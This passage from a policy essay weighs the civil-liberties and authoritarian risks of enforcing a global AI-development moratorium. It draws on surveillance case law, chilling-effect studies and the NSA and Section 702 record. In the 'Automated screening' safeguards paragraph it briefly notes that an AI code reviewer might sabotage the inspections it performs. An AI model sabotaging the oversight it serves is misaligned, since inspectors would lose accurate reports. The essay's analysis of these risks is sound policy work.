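|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Sales of AI chips; inspections only above 16 H100-equivalents | Thousands to tens of thousands of AI researchers | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and one monitored project |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's draft | Much the same | Researchers in restricted fields | Several decades | Much more intelligent human researchers |
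| Plan A | New AI chips as they leave the factory, and large data centres | Staff at AI research centres and, by one critic's account, most users of AI | About a decade, with extensions if needed | AI systems that people have good reason to trust |

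## Civil liberties: court rulings and studies of people under surveillance

Once the limit on unmonitored chips fell to one or two, inspectors would have reason to search ordinary homes, and judges would have to decide what searches to allow. Courts have already ruled on many of the methods inspectors might use, mostly in cases about cannabis, robbery or terrorism. In the United States, the main rule is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. A warrant needs probable cause and must describe the particular place to be searched (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*).

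### Heat and electricity

In January 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon, pointed a thermal camera at it from a car. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building. The agents used the scan, along with informants' tips and his electricity bills, to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search and required a warrant.

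The same rule would protect a rack of AI chips in a garage. But it applies only to devices "not in general public use", and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone for a few hundred dollars. The protection may weaken as these cameras spread.

The closest ruling on electricity is the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, a city near Chicago that owns its electricity utility, installed meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes, and kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could not refuse the meters. The judges held that collecting the readings was a search, because the data could reveal when people slept, ate and went out. Police could also infer from the readings that someone had grow lights, with more confidence than they could from a thermal image. A rack would be even easier to spot, since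 it would add about 5 kWh to every reading, day and night.

The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable, because the utility's own staff collected the data to run the grid and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if police had easier access. A moratorium that used the readings to look for offenders would remove the main reason the city won, and Sacramento's searches for cannabis farms came close to doing that.

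Monthly totals have less protection. In 2011 another federal appeals court let police obtain a suspect's ordinary meter readings without a warrant. The protection for detailed readings may be temporary. The legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (2018) that the Naperville ruling holds only until smart meters come into general public use, and most American homes now have one.

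### Records that companies hold

For decades, American police could get many business records without a warrant under the third-party doctrine, the principle that people give up their privacy in information they voluntarily share with a company. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used a court order that required less than probable cause to get 127 days of location records from the phone companies of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the FBI needed a warrant. The majority called its decision narrow and left the older rulings on bank records and dialled numbers in place.

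On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended it in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its records for phones that had been near the building. They obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data. The Court held 6–3 that this was a search, even though the period was short and Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

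The justices did not decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. If lower courts approve geofence warrants, police looking for illicit AI training will have a model for similar warrants. These could order a utility to name every address with a steady 20-kilowatt load, or an internet provider to name every pair of households that exchange gigabytes of data every half-hour. But the police in Midlothian already knew that a crime had happened, and where and when, which someone searching for unknown racks would not know.

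*Chatrie* would probably make it harder for police to get location reports from chips in people's homes. Chip sales records and cloud billing records look more like bank records, to which *Carpenter* did not extend its warrant requirement. Police could probably still get them without a warrant, which favours tracking chips over tracking people.

### Code as speech

A moratorium that also banned research would raise questions about free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because the law treated encryption as a weapon. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules let officials block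 publication with too few safeguards.

The ruling in *Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew it to hear the case again, the government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech. In 2001, a third court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting software to unlock DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech but ruled that the government could restrict it because of what it makes a computer do.

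The First Amendment would give the strongest protection to a paper explaining a better training method. It would probably give less to a file of billions of parameters that nobody can read, and running the training is closer to conduct than to speech. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* nonetheless says there is a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment gives a company the right to train a large model on data it obtained lawfully.

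A judge might still block a paper's publication if the danger seemed great enough. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The order did not keep the information secret, and the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed much of it.

### Bulk interception in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted more surveillance of people who are not suspects than its critics would like. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. GCHQ copied huge amounts of traffic from internet cables and used selectors, such as email addresses, to pick out messages for analysts to read. Campaign groups and journalists sued after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the practice.

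The judges held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to privacy, and that states may use it against serious threats if there are safeguards at every stage. The British system failed because a minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of selector to be used, and nobody had to give prior approval for selectors linked to a particular person. Britain could fix all three faults without ending bulk interception.

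A government could use this ruling to defend monitoring internet traffic for signs of illegal training. However, bulk interception mostly targets communications that cross borders, and the judges had foreign intelligence in mind more than domestic policing. The European Union's top court has been stricter. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that governments may make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data only while there is a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Each order must have a time limit, though governments can renew it. A thirty-year moratorium would need a long series of renewals, each based on evidence that the threat was still real.

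These rulings do not apply worldwide. A moratorium would have to cover China and many other countries where courts cannot block the government's surveillance.

### With a suspect and without one

Suppose an informant tells police that four people are training a forbidden model in a rented workshop. A judge who found the informant credible could approve a thermal scan, detailed meter readings, internet traffic records and a search of the building and its computers. None of the American rulings would prevent this, so police who already have a suspect hardly need new powers.

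Monitoring everyone is harder to justify because there is no suspect to name. American law has some exceptions, but they do not reach far into private homes:

- **Regulated businesses.** Inspectors may visit businesses such as gun dealers and scrapyards without a warrant, because the government regulates them so closely. Congress could try to put data centres and chip dealers in the same class. In 2015, though, the Supreme Court refused to add hotels to it.
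- **Area inspections.** In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a housing inspection if the resident objects, but allowed judges to issue one because of the condition of the whole area. This is the nearest thing to a lawful search of a whole street, but it was meant for faulty wiring and unsafe buildings, and it fits a hunt for criminals badly.
- **Checkpoints.** Police may stop every driver to look for drunk ones. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected similar checkpoints for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

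The Indianapolis police had arrested about 9% of the drivers they stopped, around a hundred times the success rate of the meter search in the earlier example, in which fewer than one alert in a thousand was real. But the justices also wrote that the Constitution would almost certainly allow a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. A government enforcing a moratorium would rely on that exception. The exception is weak support for decades of monitoring, because it covers an imminent attack, for which a roadblock lasts only hours.

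### What people do when they know someone is watching

Surveillance can harm people even if officials never question them, by making them afraid to read, search or speak. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a chance to measure this effect, because millions of people learned at the same time that the US government might see what they did online.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. He chose the articles from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising, but after June 2013 they fell by between 20% and 30%, depending on the comparison, and did not return to their earlier trend. Comparison groups, such as popular articles on other subjects, showed no similar fall.

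The timing suggests that the disclosures caused the drop, but the evidence is not conclusive. It covers only one event and one website, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The figures also do not show who stopped reading or why.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used a stronger design in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014. They collected Google Trends data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. They compared risky and harmless terms over the same weeks to control for anything that affected all searches equally. In the United States, searches for the riskiest terms fell by about 2.2 points on Google's 100-point index.

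This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than Penney's comparison, but the effect was much smaller. A separate news event that affected only searches for the risky terms could still explain some of it. People may also have moved those searches to a more private search engine instead of giving them up.

In both studies, people reacted to learning about surveillance that had already been going on for years. A government enforcing a moratorium would want people to know it was watching, because secret surveillance would deter nobody. The same publicity would discourage some lawful reading. A student looking up how to train a model on several graphics cards, or someone researching AI safety, might worry about being put on a list.

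#### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on long-term harm comes from *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 190,000 unofficial informers, or one for every 85 people. The number per person varied widely between counties.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already poor or rebellious, which would make a simple comparison of counties misleading. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some recruited more heavily than others, so otherwise similar neighbours could have very different numbers of informers. The researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the density elsewhere in the same district, which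 helps to remove purely local causes.

Many years after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more often unemployed and owned fewer businesses. Of the three studies, this one provides the strongest causal evidence. It mainly assumes that nothing else important changed at the district borders, which is uncertain because the Communist Party also organised itself by district.

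It is harder to tell how far the result applies to a moratorium. Stasi informers reported on jokes, friendships and plans to emigrate, and a report could end someone's career, whereas a whistleblower who exposes a forbidden training run reports one crime. But a large reward for informing might make people suspect their friends, which a meter reading does not. Rewards are the least intrusive way to find a small group, but they could become damaging if governments began recruiting informers throughout a profession instead of waiting for someone to come forward.

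### What bulk phone records achieved

A chilling effect may be worth accepting if surveillance prevents something terrible. The most careful public test of whether it does is a review of a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected records of nearly all calls from certain American phone companies. The records included numbers, dates and durations, but not what anyone said.

Analysts started from a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism, then looked up its contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of that third group. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, these three steps would lead from one number to about a million people.

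The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency with access to classified briefings, could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Its value lay mostly in extra leads about people already under suspicion, and these largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

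The board found no deliberate abuse, but it expected the programme to discourage journalists' sources and campaign groups, and warned of mission creep. It concluded that a programme with such harms "requires a strong showing of efficacy", which the NSA had not provided. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

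The comparison with AI is imperfect because two people planning an attack may make only a few ordinary phone calls, whereas sites training a model together have to exchange data for months, which should be easier to recognise. Even so, before a government keeps every household's traffic records, it should have to show that the records would find racks that informants and chip tracking had missed.

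### How the FBI searched Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been more useful, but agencies have a worse record of complying with it. It allowed them to collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name or address without a warrant.

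The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing comes partly from this source (McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). In 2023 the oversight board concluded that the country was safer with the programme than without it. But the board found that the searches for Americans posed the most serious privacy risks, and that the government had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. The programme's value came mainly from watching chosen foreign targets.

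A court ruling released in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). The people it searched for included crime victims, people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to one congressional candidate. The surveillance court called the problems "persistent and widespread". The FBI blamed a misunderstanding of the rules and said it had already fixed the problem.

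Reported searches then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the searches officials reviewed were compliant. These figures are incomplete. *FISA Section 702* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, describes a filtering tool that let FBI staff look for Americans' messages without anyone counting, approving or auditing the searches. The Justice Department had the tool switched off in early 2025. According to press reports, a ruling that is still classified found that the FBI went on to use a similar tool, and that the NSA and the CIA did too.

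A database for enforcing a moratorium would likely have the same problem. Rules about searches protect people only if every search counts as one, and the officials who want to search usually decide what counts. Outside supervision can also disappear. The oversight board has five seats, but only one was filled when it backed Section 702 again in April 2026 (Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

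In 2025 a federal court in New York held that agents should have had a warrant to search Section 702 data for Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident later convicted of trying to support terrorists. It was the first court to require a warrant for such searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The government argued that warrants would slow urgent work, but the searches had taken place over many months. Illegal training on a rack would also take weeks or months, so police would usually have time to ask a judge. The surveillance court takes the opposite view, and the case was still on appeal in March 2026.

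Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March and existing orders stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*). They are due to end on March 17, 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others want a warrant requirement first (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Monitoring under a moratorium law with an expiry date could likewise continue after the law expired.

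### When is the danger great enough?

European judges use a proportionality test to decide whether an intrusion is justified. The measure must have a legitimate purpose and actually serve it, no milder measure may work as well, and the benefit must outweigh the harm. American law is looser about searches, since the Supreme Court has refused to require the least intrusive search available. It is stricter about speech, and the government must usually use the least restrictive means when it restricts speech because of its content.

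The case for heavy monitoring rests on the size of the danger. A measure that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000 would save, on average, 820,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Few people who believed that figure would object to a meter inspection. Supporters can add that courts already allow searches of every airline passenger to prevent much smaller disasters.

Nobody has measured the one in 10,000, and if the possible disaster is large enough, a guess can make almost any measure look worthwhile. The size of the danger also matters only in the final weighing, not in deciding whether a measure works or whether a milder one would do.

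Whether a measure works depends heavily on how many groups break the law. Suppose monitoring finds 90% of these groups in time, and each group that escapes detection has a 5% chance of building something catastrophic.

| Groups breaking the law | Chance of catastrophe without monitoring | Chance with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

With 1,000 groups, the monitoring would intrude on everyone and achieve almost nothing. With ten, it would help a great deal, but police might find most of those groups without it, through informants and chip sales. The case for monitoring everyone is strongest in between, when there are too many groups for ordinary policing but few enough for 90% detection to matter.

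### Which methods could pass

The judgements below apply the proportionality test to the main methods, assuming that the public and the courts accept that the danger is real.

| Method | Would it work against small groups? | Is there a milder alternative? | Could it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and chip dealers | Yes, while training needs specialised chips | None as effective | Yes |
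| Rewards for whistleblowers | Sometimes, but few people know about a small group | No | Yes |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Partly, since customers can split a job | Not an obvious one | Probably |
| Meter, traffic or location data on one suspect, with a warrant | Yes, after a good tip | Rarely | Yes |
| Software on gaming cards that reports months of heavy use | Unknown, and owners could remove it | Not once a few gaming cards are enough | Perhaps |
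| Meter readings from every home | Poorly, because of false alarms | Tips and chip tracking | Probably not |
| Traffic records from every home | Poorly | Tips and chip tracking | Probably not |
| Reading everyone's files, or cameras in every home | Unproven | Almost everything above | No |

The reporting software is the most interesting of these, because it would monitor people who are not suspects but reveal far less about them than client-side scanning of messages or photos. It would be more likely to survive a court challenge if police needed a warrant to act on a report and the law barred them from using the data for anything else.

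These answers would change as training methods improved. As long as a group needs a rack of specialised chips, the option of tracking those chips is a good reason to reject household monitoring. Once a few gaming cards are enough, chip tracking is no longer an alternative, and the government could argue much more convincingly that harsher measures were necessary. But it would find it harder to show that those measures worked, because many more groups would have the means to break the law.

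## Could the enforcement apparatus enable authoritarian rule?

Courts can limit monitoring only while governments obey them, and an AI moratorium might have to outlast many governments. Some critics fear that whoever ended up controlling its enforcement could use it to crush opponents and stay in power. Their argument has five steps:

1. To find covert projects, enforcers must be able to see a great deal (chips, data centres, researchers, perhaps home computers) and must have the force to stop what they find.
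2. A single country outside the system could build superintelligence, so the system has to cover every country.
3. It has to last for decades, which gives ambitious people many chances to take it over.
4. It hides its methods from offenders and exists to prevent human extinction. Both make it hard for legislators, judges and journalists to challenge.
5. A faction that captured it could watch its opponents everywhere, with no free country left to shelter them. Its rule might never end.

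The risk of capture depends heavily on how long the enforcement apparatus operates. If the chance were 0.5% a year, the cumulative risk would be about 1.5% over three years and 14% over thirty.

The last step is the most doubtful, because it treats two different dangers as one. A national government could use its part of the system against its critics. With about 190 countries involved, that would probably happen somewhere, but a later government could undo it. It is much less likely that one faction would capture the whole system, but only that danger could be permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and social change; no totalitarian state has come close to doing this.

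### Why it matters whether anyone is outside

The best-known account of this danger is the economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan argues that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism ended because the successors of Stalin and Mao no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it worked badly. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it softened after they died.

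Those successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because there would be no other countries.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows that political unification worries him most. He doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year is enough to keep a nation afraid. He sees officials who secretly doubt the regime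 as a greater threat to its survival.

In 2008, Caplan imagined that a regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to find its doubters, but AI that reads every official's messages could now do part of that job.

An AI treaty is also much narrower than a world government. MIRI's draft leaves armies, taxes and courts with national governments. But Caplan describes how a global environmental agency strong enough to enforce its decisions could grow into a political union, and an AI agency might do the same. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the status quo does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, but that if it decayed, there would be no free country left outside it.

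He concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. So the size of each risk matters. Suppose a moratorium lowers the chance of extinction by e percentage points and raises the chance of lasting world totalitarianism by t points, and that totalitarianism is w times as bad as extinction. Considering only these two risks, the moratorium is worth having if

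e > w · t

If a moratorium moved the world a tenth of the way from Caplan's 0.1% to his 25%, t would be about 2.5. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should accept the moratorium if it cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, but reject it if it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make w greater than 1. However, he does not seem very alarmed. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

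### Watching chips and watching research

An expert on AI computing who advised the US government on chip export controls thinks advocates of a slowdown have overlooked this trade-off, often presenting the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. The expert argues that whether the delay is harmless depends on how governments bring it about, and that draconian control of chips could cause an irreversible catastrophe of its own by helping a regime entrench itself. The danger is greater while democracy is in retreat, because more leaders would be willing to abuse the controls.

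Supporters often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without becoming tyrannies. The expert thinks the comparison fails. Uranium's two main uses are bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. AI chips have many lawful uses, so inspectors would have to monitor what users do with them. The expert spent months looking for a technical way to detect dangerous uses without intruding on the others, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

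This is too pessimistic about data centres, where simple chip readings can often reveal training without exposing its content. It seems right about home computers, though, because their owners could tamper with the readings. The expert accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, so the dispute is mainly about how strict controls should be.

Carlsmith has a similar worry. He already finds controls on computing power somewhat frightening, but calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is doing forbidden research "much scarier". Inspectors looking for chips can leave a building that has none, but to find forbidden research they have to follow people, read what they write and find out whom they meet, as secret police do to dissidents.

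He also worries about who would hold the power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral regulator, because the United States would expect some inspectors to pass its AI secrets to China. Governments might respond by merging their projects into one, or the strongest country might impose the rules by force. In either case, whoever made the rules would also control the most powerful AI.

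This objection applies more to plans that let AI advance under supervision, such as Plan A, than to a complete halt, which creates no stronger AI for the enforcers to control. But a complete halt probably depends more on restricting research, and therefore on the surveillance that Carlsmith finds scarier. He also fears that restraint could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian countries. He does not claim to know the overall effect, since a slowdown would also give societies time to build checks on the power AI brings.

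### What surveillance has done for governments

The best evidence that AI surveillance helps rulers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies.

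Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police budgets. If facial recognition reduces unrest, weather that usually leads to protests should have a smaller effect where the police already have more of the technology.

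A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to about a half. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

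The study shows technology strengthening an already authoritarian regime, which is different from turning a democracy into one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) reports that in Beraja's data, mature democracies that imported surveillance AI did not become less democratic. Weak democracies did, whether they bought it from China or the United States, although their decline may have begun before the imports. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* also emphasises existing institutions. This is only partly reassuring, because a moratorium has to cover weak democracies and dictatorships too.

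The findings also apply better to some kinds of monitoring than others. A dictator could learn a great deal about who was planning a protest from software on every home computer, but would learn little from a register of AI chips.

Mature democracies have more trouble with mission creep, and Britain is a well-documented case. The government promoted the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 largely as a way to control surveillance of terrorists and serious criminals, but the law also let local councils secretly watch people over minor offences. In 2008, council officials in Poole followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area, which they did. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later counted more than 8,000 council operations over two years, including some over dog fouling.

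In 2010 a tribunal ruled that Poole had acted unlawfully. Since 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and have mostly had to limit it to offences punishable by six months or more in prison. Britain did not slide towards dictatorship, and its institutions corrected the abuse within about four years, but only because the family found out. Under a moratorium, governments might likewise extend monitoring software on home computers to piracy or benefit fraud first, and most people it flagged would never find out.

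### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of their plan, including centralizing control of AI infrastructure and tracking researchers. But they think the present race carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, they expect perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to prepare institutions that could share that power.

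This reply is strong even for someone who thinks alignment will be easy, because the better a superintelligence obeys, the more power it gives whoever commands it. In the inequality above, t could be negative. For example, if racing had a 10% chance of ending in permanent rule by a small group and a halt had a 2.5% chance, the halt would reduce both dangers. These numbers are invented, but Caplan's argument doesn't rule them out.

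Caplan doubted that anyone could take over the world this way, because he thought modern communications would spread a breakthrough to other countries too soon. That was a reasonable view in 2008, but an AI that speeds up its own development might extend its owner's lead before rivals could copy it.

Scher and colleagues add that states already hold many of the necessary powers. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, including of people in the United States, controls sensitive exports, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They argue that if a moratorium added new powers, governments could limit the danger by sharing control between countries, defining each power narrowly and being open about its use.

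The reply is convincing for a moratorium enforced by monitoring data centres and chip dealers. Enforcing it would require some new powers, but they would give a ruler little control over ordinary citizens.

### If monitoring reaches home computers

MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to make monitoring personal computers unnecessary, and MIRI did not write this reply for a system that monitors them. If those restrictions failed, most of the reply would be weaker.

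Existing powers would not be a close precedent for monitoring personal computers. International inspectors watch roughly 1,300 nuclear sites, whereas hundreds of millions of people own personal computers, and no democracy has put a government monitor on nearly all of them. The monitoring would also be harder to keep narrow. Unlike a list of chip owners, which can't reveal who reads a banned newspaper, monitoring software would run on the computer that holds a person's messages and files, and a single update could change what it looks for.

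Shared international control would protect countries from each other more than it would protect citizens from their own governments. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have a veto, but neither has much reason to use it on behalf of the other's dissidents. An autocrat could install monitors on every computer and call them treaty compliance, and other governments would find it awkward to object to a system they had demanded.

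Twelve years into a moratorium, the comparison with racing would still apply, but it would be less decisive because governments might have a third choice, such as a single slow project under joint supervision. They would have to compare monitoring every home with that project as well as with an open race. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* offers a sensible test for the comparison: mass surveillance is good only if it stops the catastrophe and doesn't do more harm afterwards. The essay expresses doubt that it would meet either condition under any familiar form of government.

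Restricting research early looks less dangerous than monitoring computers later, even though Carlsmith is right that watching researchers is worse than watching chips. Restricting research would take away much of the privacy of tens of thousands of researchers, but monitoring hundreds of millions of computers would give a government power over nearly the whole electorate, including the opposition politicians and journalists who might expose abuses.

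### Safeguards

Carlsmith suggests several possible protections for international institutions, including independent oversight bodies, expiry dates and transparency. Each would stop only some abuses.

**Splitting authority** would prevent any one official or agency from ordering a search alone. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Suppose that at least three of five bodies must agree to use a power, and that each has an independent 10% chance of coming under one faction's control. The chance that the faction controls at least three is about 0.9%. But if one party appoints all five, the faction is likely to gain control of them together, and the chance rises to near 10%. Splitting authority also protects cheats, because three bodies that wanted to shield a covert project could block every search for it. The Chemical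 Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but no country has yet used that right.

**Sunset clauses.** An expiry date keeps a power from surviving simply because nobody repeals it, but legislators can still renew it out of habit or fear. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, including the one used to justify the bulk collection of phone records. It is harder to put a sunset clause on a moratorium, because supporters would say that a lapse of even a few months could allow someone to build superintelligence. Monitoring equipment can also keep working after the law behind it expires. If the chips stopped reporting unless several bodies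 renewed their digital keys, the surveillance would end along with the legal power, at least until someone found a way to bypass that requirement.

**Automated screening.** Scher's code-reviewing software would show inspectors only violations, and a monitor on a home computer could report only forbidden training. This would prevent officials from browsing people's files, the abuse most familiar from the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. As with client-side scanning, though, whoever controlled the software could expand what counts as a violation. Publishing the code and requiring every computer to run the same version would expose such a change, but would also help offenders evade the software. Scher adds that an AI reviewer might try to sabotage the inspections.

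**Public audit.** Regular figures on searches, false alarms and offences found would make it harder to hide that a programme was useless or growing. If the law had required Sacramento's police to publish how many flagged homes contained a cannabis farm, the figure might have ended or saved their programme much sooner. But auditors can count only what officials record, and governments would want to keep some intelligence methods secret. An audit that nobody has to act on may be worse than none. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six AI systems in democracies and autocracies. The researchers use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures without real enforcement, which a government can exploit or take over.

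Permanent logs and independent inspectors work well against officials who abuse their access for private reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general disclosed 12 cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade, several of them by staff who had spied on partners or former partners. These checks work much less well when leaders order the abuse, because those leaders often appoint the inspectors or leave their posts empty. Adding another layer of supervisors only moves the problem up a level. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay written with the help of AI systems, makes a related point about officials and leaders who explain away unwelcome evidence. Someone has to decide whether an odd instrument reading is an accounting error or a covert project, and that person may have strong reasons to prefer one answer.

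These measures would do a lot to prevent petty abuse and slow expansion. But nearly all of them depend on courts, elections and a free press that can punish a government for ignoring them. They would therefore offer the least protection in dictatorships, which a worldwide moratorium would also have to include.

### Cheap monitoring without a moratorium

Secret police used to need enormous numbers of people. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, which takes nearly two hours to listen to, so one listener working eight hours could cover four or five people. Listening to all 340 million Americans would take about 75 million listeners. For under a dollar, an AI model priced at 10 cents per million tokens could read a transcript of everything one person said in a year. Covering the whole country would cost about $260 million a year, not counting microphones and transcription.

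The need for staff also limited rulers' power, because informers could talk and officers could refuse orders. In the Chinese data, local police hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Governments are already buying these tools for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. China has made about 250 export deals for facial-recognition AI and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies account for 44% of the Chinese deals and 24% of the American ones. *How AI is powering transnational repression*, by ECNL, a European group that defends civil society organisations, describes governments using AI to track critics who have fled abroad. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that many people in the United States who once worried mainly about companies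 collecting data now worry that the government will use personal data against them.

Rejecting a moratorium would therefore not keep a country free of mass surveillance, and some of the risk critics attribute to enforcement exists anyway. A moratorium could still increase that risk, because it would give governments a legal duty to monitor, a justification that is hard to dispute, and access to places street cameras don't reach, such as people's computers. It would keep governments from getting much better AI for surveillance, but the models needed to read everyone's messages already exist, and MIRI's draft would allow them to keep running.
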